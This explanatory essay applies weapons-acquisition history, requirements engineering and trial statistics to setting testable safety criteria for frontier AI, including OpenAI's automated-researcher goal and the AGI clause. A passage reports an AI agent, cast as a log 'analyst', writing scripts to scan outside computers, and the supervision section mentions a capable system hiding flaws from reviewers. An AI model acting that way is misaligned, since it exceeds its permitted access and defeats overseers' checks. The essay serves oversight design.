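The Navy then altered the design heavily. It lengthened the hull by about 24 feet, fitted American weapons and larger generators, and applied its own standards for surviving damage. USNI News, which covers the Navy, reported in 2024 that the new ship had less than 15% in common with the FREMM, down from about 85% at one point. As the changes accumulated, the FREMM's record became a less reliable guide to how the new ship would perform.

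Construction began in August 2022, before the design was complete. In 2024, GAO reported that the first ship was three years late and more than 10% heavier than originally estimated. It also criticised the Navy for measuring design progress largely by the number of documents finished, with too little regard for their quality. Because design changes had added weight, the Navy was considering lowering the speed requirement, which nobody had originally wanted to change.

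In November 2025, the Navy cancelled four of the six ships it had ordered and kept the two already under construction. Changing requirements only partly explain the cancellation. The Navy knew from the start that it wanted American weapons and its own safety standards, so it probably also underestimated the work needed to adapt the parent ship, which is closer to McNicol's unrealistic baseline. A limit on the share of the parent design that could change, with a new review if the Navy exceeded it, might have exposed the problem before construction began.

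### Remedies and their record

Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that GAO's latest annual review covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, and that the average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the costliest programmes were delaying interim milestones, and that several had not set new delivery dates. A programme that misses a milestone but keeps its final date must either finish the remaining work faster than planned or deliver late.

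A frozen baseline makes such slippage visible, but programmes often replace their baselines. Of 43 programmes that gave GAO data for its 2008 report, 58% had replaced theirs at least once, and the V-22 aircraft programme had done so ten times. A new baseline can be sensible, since nobody can manage work against an impossible schedule, but the Pentagon could still keep the original alongside it. McNicol measures cost growth from the original baseline even where the Nunn-McCurdy law on severe cost overruns has forced a programme to adopt a new one.

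A change board is a group that considers how each proposed change would affect cost, schedule and testing, and whose approval is required before the change can go ahead. In 2008, Congress made these boards compulsory for major weapon programmes. They can reject changes that are merely convenient, and they record who approved the rest. But none of the studies above isolates their effect on cost, and boards cannot prevent new kinds of war, which can force requirements to change.

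There is better evidence for proving technology before committing to it. In 1969, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard introduced a policy of "fly before you buy" and stricter reviews at each stage. In *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process*, McNicol, Tate and colleagues (2016) counted the programmes from lean budget years whose procurement cost per weapon grew by at least 143%. These made up 3 of 16 programmes before Packard's reforms, 1 of 70 between 1970 and 1993, and 7 of 27 from 1994 to 2000, when the Pentagon relaxed its central oversight.

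Earlier testing was only part of the reason. Packard also abandoned contracts that fixed the price of development and production together, and McNicol thinks this explains a substantial part of the improvement. But GAO's figures also support the case for testing early. In 2008, development costs had grown 44% more in programmes that started with immature technology than in those that started with mature technology. Only 12% of programmes had fully matured all their critical technologies at the start. RAND's *Extreme Cost Growth* lists premature approval of full development among the common features of the six worst programmes its researchers studied.

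In incremental acquisition, the military expects requirements to change, so it buys a simple version first, learns from using it, and then sets the requirements for the next version. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) observes that leading companies adjust their cost and schedule goals as customers' needs change, and still finish quickly. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to secure long-term funding early, sometimes before it knows what it needs.

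An incremental plan does not by itself prevent cost growth and delay. Future Combat Systems had one, and so did the VH-71 presidential helicopter, which the Pentagon cancelled after spending $3.7 billion. The helicopter's managers received approval for development and production at the same time, which left them little chance to learn from development before starting production. In 2026, GAO found a milder version of this problem in the Pentagon's fast route for projects that should take no more than five years, where some projects began with technologies that needed more time. Increments probably work best when each is small enough to build with existing technology, as with the two-week cycles that rescued the FBI's Sentinel system.

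### What carries over to AI

When an army changes a requirement, it usually has to negotiate a new price with a contractor, which leaves a record. A frontier AI company is both the customer and the builder, so it can change a requirement in a meeting at little visible cost, and repeated changes may never show up as an overrun. A fixed baseline would make a lowered standard visible, as with the bank's two-second limit. This matters because AI companies have already revised their published safety policies.

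A ban on changes would prevent developers from applying what they learn from testing. As in incremental acquisition, the company could instead fix the criteria for each training run before it starts and revise them for the next. If it wants to loosen a criterion during a run, it could first record the result under the old one. It could tighten a criterion at any time, so that it can respond to a newly discovered danger before the next run.

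Retesting is harder for AI than for weapons. Engineers who change a vehicle's brakes can usually work out which other parts the change affects. Further training, however, can alter an AI model's behaviour in ways that its developers did not intend and cannot reliably predict. After a substantial change, a company may therefore have to repeat all its safety tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change.

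McNicol's account of optimism may also apply to AI companies. A company competing for investors and customers has reasons to promise that a safeguard will be ready by the time it is needed, much as a programme manager has reasons to promise a cheap aircraft. Cost data cannot show how often AI companies promise too much or how much harm this might do. But a fairly direct equivalent of Packard's approach would be to require the company to show that the safeguard works on an existing model before starting the training run that depends on it.

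## Turning an open-ended capability goal into a testable requirement

A fixed baseline helps only if it contains something checkable. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it has published a short description of this goal but no criterion for judging whether it has been met. Requirements engineers have a fairly standard method for making such a goal testable. They break it into parts, identify what could prevent each part from being achieved, make someone responsible for each part and attach numbers to it. This method works quite well for the routine parts of research and less well for choosing what to study.

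### What OpenAI has announced

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

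On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI that can complete "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition includes a task length but no success rate, so a system that finishes a third of such tasks and one that finishes nearly all of them could both qualify. It also doesn't specify how much direction is allowed, so a researcher could correct the model every hour or come back only after three days.

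Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the grade. The objection is fair, but self-grading would matter less if OpenAI had published a threshold in advance, because outsiders could then have checked the results against it.

The most relevant evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that write and run code to complete a task. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. It counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which may exclude much of the more ambiguous research. Even among successful tasks of four to eight hours, well short of "a few days", more than half over the previous six months involved at least one human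 intervention.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. "At least three agent-workdays per human workday" would be an easy criterion to check but a poor one to use. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that repeated the same failed repair all night would raise the figure. OpenAI warns that measures of activity are hard to interpret. For example, the number of experiments per researcher has risen, but so has the computing power available to run them.

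Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had offered a more informal standard in July. He told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. One person's preference is weak evidence, but his remark compares the model with a person, whereas OpenAI's definition makes a human comparison only for the length of the task.

The 2028 goal is less settled. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI describes one that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. The news aggregator Particle.news describes a group of agents that would also take on projects in business and policy. A system could satisfy one of these descriptions and fail another, so writing a test first requires establishing which one OpenAI means.

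### Breaking the goal into parts

The computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde helped develop goal-oriented requirements engineering, a method for turning open-ended goals into testable requirements. The engineer asks why someone wants a goal, which leads to a broader one, and how they could achieve it, which leads to narrower ones.

OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper, help to solve alignment and produce better defences against dangerous AI systems. These aims can justify different systems. If the main purpose is alignment, an automated researcher that only makes models more capable would be a failure, however productive it was. Asking why the system is wanted therefore helps with validation, because the engineer can compare the written requirement with that purpose.

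For the second question, the research group Epoch AI already has a list that divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI used this list to classify what its agents do. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August 2026. That measure probably understates the importance of planning, because a decision about what to study can fit in one sentence while the code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also confirms that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

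Next comes obstacle analysis, in which the engineer looks for conditions that would defeat each sub-goal. An obstacle often leads to a new requirement. Sometimes the engineer weakens the original goal instead, or accepts the risk and records it. The engineer keeps dividing the sub-goals until a single person, team or piece of software can be responsible for each one. For an automated researcher, part of the result might look like this:

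| Sub-goal | Obstacle | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose questions worth studying | The system prefers questions on which it can easily show progress | The research director, who approves each project |
| Run experiments within set limits | The system reaches computers outside its test environment | The security team |
| Interpret results correctly | A bug, or test answers in the training data, makes a useless method look good | A second team, which repeats the experiment |
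| Keep people able to supervise | Agents produce more work than people can check | The head of research, who limits the number of agents |

The last obstacle is that supervision time grows with the number of agents. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, each researcher has about 25 agent-hours of work to supervise each day. If checking an hour of that work takes six minutes, supervision takes two and a half hours a day. With ten times as many agents, it would take 25. The company would then have to check faster, check only a sample or run fewer agents, and the phrase "under human supervision" doesn't specify which.

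Van Lamsweerde's method separates what the software must do from what it relies on others to do. The engineer can require the system to send a reviewer every finding along with the code that produced it. Running that code is up to the reviewer, so it is an expectation, which no change to the software can guarantee.

### Adding a scale and a human baseline

Tom Gilb, a software consultant, designed a notation called Planguage for putting numbers on qualities that people tend to describe with adjectives. Each quality gets a scale, which defines what to measure, and a meter, which defines how to measure it. Whoever writes the requirement then records at least two levels, a minimum below which the system fails and a target. They should ideally record the past level too, so that readers can see how large an improvement the target requires.

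Having two levels partly solves the problem of near misses. If the minimum is 50% and the target is 80%, a result of 79% misses the target but is still acceptable, so nobody has to argue that it is really 80%. The same argument can still arise at 49%. Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere requirements template similarly attaches a measurement, called a fit criterion, to each requirement so that testers can tell whether a solution meets it.

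Acceptance thresholds for an AI can come from human performance. Berry argues that because nobody can write a complete rule for a task like recognising stop signs, the specification has to describe how well the AI imitates humans who do the task. In Berry's method, human experts classify a set of images. The experimenters then calculate the experts' average recall (the share of the right answers they find) and average precision (the share of their answers that are right), and use these averages as the thresholds for the AI.

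Berry's specification also includes the relative importance of the measures, because an AI can often improve its recall only by giving up some precision. If people will check the output, the specification must include how long they take to judge an item. It should also cover any data the AI needs to work properly, including its training data. Under the same method, OpenAI would first measure its own researchers. If skilled people finish only 70% of three-day tasks within three days, a minimum of 80% would require the AI to do better than a skilled researcher.

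A self-driving car that matches human recall and precision on stop signs could still have more accidents than a human driver, although Berry argues that it won't. A person who misses one sign in a hundred probably misses different signs on different days, while a car might miss the same half-hidden sign every time it passes, as would every other car with the same software. An automated researcher has this problem too, since a company can run thousands of copies with the same blind spot. A human baseline also can't be used to set requirements for work that no human can do.

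Berry borrows a formula from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, that shows where such a specification can fail:

*D, S ⊢ R*

*R* is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. *S* is the specification of the system's behaviour. *D* is the set of assumptions about the world outside the system. The formula means that *D* and *S* together must guarantee *R*. Suppose that *R* is "no false finding influences the next training run", and *S* is "the system sends every finding to a reviewer with its code". *S* guarantees *R* only under the assumption that reviewers rerun the code and notice any errors. If a reviewer gets 40 findings in a day, that assumption is probably false, and the company may fail to meet its requirement even though the system meets its specification. Berry stresses that whether the whole formula is true is an empirical question, so the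 company has to test the reviewers as well as the model.

### Three illustrative criteria

The criteria below are illustrations of how OpenAI's goal could become testable. OpenAI has not adopted them, and the numbers are only starting points.

| Part | Unaided tasks | Choice of research | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of research tasks the system completes correctly without help | Share of paired projects in which judges prefer the system's to a human researcher's | Share of planted serious flaws that reviewers catch |
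| Number | Minimum 50%, target 80% | Minimum 40%, target 50% | Minimum 95%, target 99% |
| Test conditions | 200 unseen tasks that each took a skilled researcher two to five days; one attempt; fixed computing budget | 40 pairs of three-month projects; same field and budget; judges don't know which is which | 100 flawed reports among 1,000; normal workload; reviewers don't know which are flawed |
| Consequence | Pass: staff may assign week-long tasks. Fail: tasks stay under a day | Pass: the system may propose projects for the main research programme. Fail: people keep choosing | Pass: the number of agents may stay the same. Fail: the company halves it and tests again |
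| Who decides, by when | Head of an evaluation team outside research, within 10 working days | Panel with a majority of outsiders, within 30 days | Head of security, within 5 working days |

The first criterion is the easiest to apply, and OpenAI's data suggest that it would have been hard to meet in the first half of 2026. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, then agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided, even if they eventually succeeded at every one. The comparison is rough, because some interventions may have been unnecessary and agents may have improved by the end of the period. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, since the intern definition allows for human direction, but it shows how much the claim depends on the words "under human direction".

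The number of tasks a test needs depends on how certain the company wants to be of the result. The score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out what it is supposed to do there. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on it with the testers' standard software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. At a pass mark of 80%, Astra would have passed only with the adapter. Unless the company fixes the set-up in advance, it can choose the favourable one afterwards.

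The unaided-tasks criterion does not test the choice of what to study, because someone has already chosen every task. It also samples only work that people finished, so it excludes problems the researchers could not solve, even though an automated researcher may be most valuable on those.

The second criterion fills part of this gap. It has all five parts, but its form is weaker because its measure is a vote, so the result depends on who the judges are. They may favour a fashionable topic or a well-written report. The test takes three months, by which time the company may have replaced the model, and a project's value may take years to appear. Requiring a second team to reproduce each project's main result would remove some false findings, but trivial results can also be reproduced.

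The supervision criterion tests the company more than the AI. It addresses the assumption about reviewers in Zave and Jackson's formula. Its main weakness is that the people who plant the flaws may not think of the ones a very capable system would produce, especially if the system were trying to hide them. A high catch rate can also still let many flaws through. If reviewers catch 95% of serious flaws, they miss about one a month when the agents produce 20, and ten when the agents produce 200. The criterion would therefore need a limit on the number of missed flaws as well.

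A system that passed all three tests could still be dangerous. For instance, none of the tests measures whether it could be misused to attack other computers, so separate danger thresholds would have to cover that. Passing the tests could support a claim that OpenAI had built a useful researcher that people can supervise at a stated scale. That claim is narrower than the original goal, but outsiders could check it.

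### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money for OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI reached a capability goal. The goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do. The companies' 2019 contract, which later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). If OpenAI achieved it, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology.

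The definition gives a rough measure but no number or test conditions. "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages earned. A system that could do all office work and no physical work might pass under one reading and fail under another. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also asks whether anyone could measure this before companies use the system, or when legal and ethical concerns slow its adoption.

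OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more exact criterion for AGI in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that they would count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors. Those profits were about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

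This added a number but made validation harder. A good advertising system might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work. A system that did outperform them might earn much less if competitors offered similar ones and drove down the price. The condition was also reportedly the ability to generate the profits, so anyone judging whether it had been met before the money arrived would have had to rely on a forecast.

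It was also unclear for a long time who should decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI alone could originally declare it, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had a financial reason to, since its payments to Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20% of revenue, would essentially end if AGI arrived. On revenue of $30 billion, those payments would be $6 billion a year.

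In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel fixed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still controlled the timing because the panel would act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. The announcement didn't include a definition or test for the panel to use, or a deadline for its decision. The agreement also made some terms depend less on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

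The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition was unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention the AGI clause, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", but gave no definition or test. Under the earlier agreement, a formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars at stake.

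Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After disputes over vaguely worded bonds, the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Such a trigger can miss a disaster, since a slow storm can flood a city without reaching the specified speed. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted a similar trade-off when they replaced a capability with dates and a cap. This suited them because they mainly wanted to know who would pay whom. A company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train can't make the same substitution, because the danger depends on what the model can do.

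### Requirements that teams discover by testing

People who build AI agents professionally often begin without a complete specification. For *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States about how they decide what an agent must do. The researchers describe a four-phase loop in which a team works out roughly what the client needs, builds a version of the agent, evaluates how it behaves and discovers requirements that nobody had written down, before repeating the process.

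The researchers attribute this mainly to the unpredictability of the underlying models. An agent can respond differently to the same request, so a team can't check for one correct output. It has to describe acceptable behaviour and judge many runs. One practitioner's acceptance criterion was that the agent should at least pass the edge cases that the team and client had identified together. Another argued that defining requirements and defining the evaluation criteria should be the same activity.

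Failures were an important source of new requirements. One team reviewed its agent's mistakes and added a requirement that the agent avoid unjustified confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. In another case, developers had told an agent that it was an "analyst" of computer logs. The agent took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers, so a practitioner proposed rewriting its instructions.

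Cannavale and colleagues contrast this with goal-oriented methods such as van Lamsweerde's, which assume that engineers write the system's reasoning themselves. Developers influence an AI agent more indirectly, through its instructions and tools, so even if they divide a goal into clear parts, the agent may pursue those parts in ways they didn't expect. The obstacle table above probably wouldn't have included the over-eager log analyst until somebody had seen that behaviour.

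In one counter-example from the study, a practitioner on a small, well-defined project wrote a simple specification at the start and found it nearly right. The study relied partly on convenience sampling, and more than half of the practitioners worked for companies that build systems for outside clients. Their accounts show how teams work, but not whether teams that discover requirements along the way build better agents than teams that try harder to write them first.

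Frontier AI companies differ from these teams in two ways. In most of the projects, the client made the final decision, so the builders couldn't declare a disappointing agent good enough. A company training its own frontier model usually has no such client. The loop also depends on failures doing little harm. Developers can learn from a log-analysis agent that scans a few outside computers without much harm being done, but a much more capable model might do serious damage the first time it exposed a missing requirement.

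### Can anyone specify research in advance?

Many researchers would object to setting testable requirements in advance, because a company can't know what its research will find. OpenAI found that GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, could write simple programs, although OpenAI hadn't specifically trained it to. A requirement written beforehand would not have included programming, and a manager who applied it strictly might have treated the discovery as a distraction. Targets can also distort the work. Researchers whose budgets depend on a score will look for ways to raise it, including ways that have little to do with the original goal.

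The usual reply is that a company can decide what evidence it needs before committing more resources, without predicting what the research will find. Suppose it gives a team two weeks and 1% of the month's computing power to try a new training method. If the method matches the current one on a fixed set of tests while using at least 20% less computing power, the research director decides within a week whether to give the team ten times as much computing power. If it doesn't, the experiment ends.

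This answers much of the objection, but methods that work only at a large scale would fail the two-week trial. Lowering the 20% hurdle would let more of these methods through, but it would also waste more computing on bad ideas. A company could reserve part of its budget for projects that fail the test but that an experienced researcher still believes in. That seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary research, where a wrong decision usually means, at worst, a missed opportunity or a wasted month.

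The objection is strongest against criteria for deciding that the goal has been reached. People may not be able to write a convincing test for a "true automated AI researcher" until they have seen what such systems are good at, and the AGI clause suggests that a premature definition can cause years of trouble. The objection is much weaker against criteria for what to permit. OpenAI can decide how many agents one person may supervise, and what evidence it wants before an automated researcher may choose its own projects, without knowing what the system will discover.

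Limits on effects need even less foresight. The developers of the log-analysis agent didn't foresee that the word "analyst" would lead it to scan other people's computers. They could still have required it to contact only machines on a fixed list, and blocked all other connections. That rule would have covered the scanning whatever its cause. But such limits work only for harms that somebody can describe in advance, so a new kind of harm may not cross any of them.

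OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. The proposal doesn't depend on predicting what a more intelligent system would discover, but it does need a definition of a step. A company can't measure a model's abilities before training it, so if the safeguards have to come first, the step must be defined by something the company knows beforehand, such as the amount of computing it plans to use.

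The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft already contained a measure of this kind. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. Computing power is easy to count, but better training methods let companies build more capable models with the same amount. A limit that allowed only one step up in capability in 2026 might therefore allow two by 2028, unless the companies had also agreed when to lower it.

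## How much testing a pass mark needs

After writing a criterion, a company must decide how many trials to run. With too few, an unsafe system can easily pass by luck. The basic calculation of how many are needed is simple, but it is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of AI models often meet neither condition, so a company usually needs more trials than it would calculate this way.

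### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent contacts computers without permission. The company gives the agent *n* tasks and sees no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent breaks the rule on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tasks support the claim "below 1%" with 95% confidence, and the claim "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000.

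The 95% is the chance that the test detects an agent with a 1% violation rate, since such an agent would get through 300 tasks without a violation about one time in 20. An agent that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

The right limit depends on how much the company will use the agent. At 100,000 tasks a day, a 1% rate means 1,000 violations a day, and even 1 in 10,000 means ten. But testing for a rate that low is slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that about 1,000 runs should take a day in theory but typically take one to two weeks, because equipment breaks and people have to check suspicious results. Short, automatically graded tasks would go faster, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 runs, 30 times as many. Demonstrating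 the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours this way would take three billion hours without a failure.

Pass marks in the middle of the scale have a similar problem. The illustrative criterion for an automated researcher required a score of at least 50% on 200 tasks. A system that would complete 45% of such tasks in the long run has about a 9% chance of passing, and one that would complete exactly 50% has only about an even chance.

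### False passes and false stops

A false pass means accepting a system that should have failed, and a false stop means halting one that should have been accepted. Suppose the company considers a 1% violation rate unacceptable and a 0.1% rate acceptable. Under the rule "no failures in 300", an agent with a 1% violation rate passes about 5% of the time. An agent with a 0.1% rate is stopped about 26% of the time, because even a rare violation has 300 chances to appear.

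The company can reduce false stops without letting more bad agents through, but it has to run more trials:

| Rule | Agent that fails 1% of the time passes | Agent that fails 0.1% of the time is stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| No failures in 300 | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| At most one failure in 475 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| At most two failures in 630 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

A rule that permits two failures is as likely to reject the bad agent as the rule that permits none. However, a single violation should halt the work if it is serious enough, whatever the average rate.

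Grading errors can also cause false stops. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), an AI model graded nearly 59,000 answers, and an audit found that about 0.3% of them might have been wrongly marked as failures. That error rate is excellent for comparing models. But if a grader wrongly failed 0.3% of an agent's runs, a flawless agent would have a 59% chance of breaking the rule "no failures in 300". A person should therefore check each reported failure before the company counts it. People should also check some of the passes, because a missed violation could let an agent pass when it should have failed.

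### What each mistake costs

With a fixed number of trials, making false passes rarer makes false stops more common, so the pass mark should depend on how much harm each does. Suppose that of 1,000 agents submitted for testing, 100 have the 1% violation rate and 900 have the 0.1% rate. The rule "no failures in 300" passes about 5 of the bad agents and stops 233 of the good ones, while the looser "no failures in 100" passes 37 and stops 86. The stricter rule therefore prevents about 32 false passes but causes 148 more false stops, so it is worth using if a false pass does more than about five times as much harm as a false stop.

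If only 10 of the 1,000 agents were bad, a false pass would have to do about 50 times as much harm. A company with a good record might use this to defend a looser rule. But a new kind of model may not resemble the earlier ones, and a false pass could do thousands of times as much harm as a delay. Nobody knows these figures precisely, but writing down rough ones lets other people see what the company assumed when it chose the pass mark.

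The harm from a false stop also depends on what the stop involves. Managers will want strong evidence before scrapping a training run that took three months, but the company can tolerate many more false alarms if a stop means pausing for two days while engineers run more tests.

### Checking more than once

A company that tests a model repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. Medical researchers have the same problem when they examine the results of a clinical trial before it ends. Suppose a drug has no effect and researchers check the results five times, at equal intervals, accepting a 5% risk of error each time. The chance that at least one check wrongly finds an effect is about 14%. The chance would be 23% if each check used only new patients, but later checks include the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.

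Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter level every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is extremely strict at first and relaxes towards the end. For five checks, the evidence has to reach these levels:

| Check | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
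| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall risk of a false finding | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop a trial early. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary leaves the final check almost as sensitive as it would have been if it were the only one. Many researchers prefer it because they don't want to end a trial based on results from only a few early patients.

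These boundaries suit a trial meant to prove a benefit, since a false finding could put a useless drug on the market. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary would be a bad way to detect harm, because at the first check researchers would need overwhelming evidence of harm before they stopped giving people the drug. Researchers therefore often set a looser boundary for harm than for benefit, and the independent boards that monitor trials can also stop them on their own judgement.

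Proving that a model is safe enough to continue is an AI company's equivalent of proving a benefit, so the company should be stricter about repeated attempts to pass than about repeated alarms. An agent with a 1% violation rate has a 5% chance of falsely passing a test that requires "no failures in 300", and this rises to 22% if the company allows up to five attempts. This matters especially for resume criteria, because a company that has paused a run has a strong reason to keep testing until it can restart.

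Finding no evidence of danger is also different from having evidence of safety. After 20 tasks without a violation, an engineer could truthfully report no sign of a problem, but the violation rate could still be as high as 14%.

But the risk of a false alarm does add up over repeated checks during training, because the model changes between checks and each one needs new data. If a company applied "no failures in 300" every week for five weeks to a model whose failure rate stayed at the acceptable 0.1%, it would have a 78% chance of stopping at least once. Managers who had seen several false alarms might start to ignore alarms.

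One solution is to plan a second stage. If the agent fails any of the first 300 tasks, the company pauses the run and gives the agent 330 more. The agent passes if it has failed no more than two of the 630. This cuts the chance of a lasting false stop from 26% to 2.3%, but raises the chance of a false pass from 4.9% to 8.1%, because a bad agent now has two chances to pass. The company can calculate this increase in advance and add tasks if it is too large. It can't do that if it decides to retest only after seeing a disappointing result.

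### Why 300 trials may be worth 50

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 tasks were 50 tasks repeated six times. If the agent always did the same thing on the same task, the repeats would add no evidence, and a clean record would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6%.

Real models fall somewhere between these cases. METR runs each of its tasks six times. On tasks of about the length that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, could complete half the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A standard correction for this is

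effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between trials in the same group. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, *ρ* would be about 0.67, and six runs of one task would be worth about 1.4 independent ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures consistency more directly. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of simple tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Each family has four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. They gave each of 18 models six attempts at every version, and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all of 16 attempts right, four at each version. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but would get all 16 right in an estimated 86% of families on average.

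| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16 if tries were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. Both models did much better than that because their failures cluster on certain prompts. This clustering helps users whose tasks avoid those prompts, but it makes failures harder to find in testing, because a tester can repeat the other prompts thousands of times without finding the problem.

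Changing the prompt reveals much more than repeating it. Among the 12 best models, failure on one version of a task only weakly predicted failure on the others, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. By the formula above, the exam's 544 prompts give about as much information as 340 to 430 unrelated ones. A company with a fixed budget should usually spend it on new prompts instead of repeats. Even a small change can matter. In one family of spatial puzzles, a single version accounted for 78 of the 89 failures, and 15 of the 18 models failed it at least once.

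These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had already got wrong. That makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original prompts correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on a single try.

### How tests wear out

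A test can become less informative even if nobody changes it. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix real faults in software, was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

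These two faults push the score in opposite directions, so a company can't assume that an old test errs on the safe side. The consequences also depend on what a high score means. Leaked answers can cause a false stop if a high score is meant to show dangerous capability, or a false pass if it is meant to show safe behaviour, because the model may have learned the answers without learning the behaviour.

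Keeping questions secret slows this down. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and withheld the other 432. But secrecy doesn't help when models become too good for a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) using tests that still distinguish between models as they improve, and describes how developers replace tests that no longer do.

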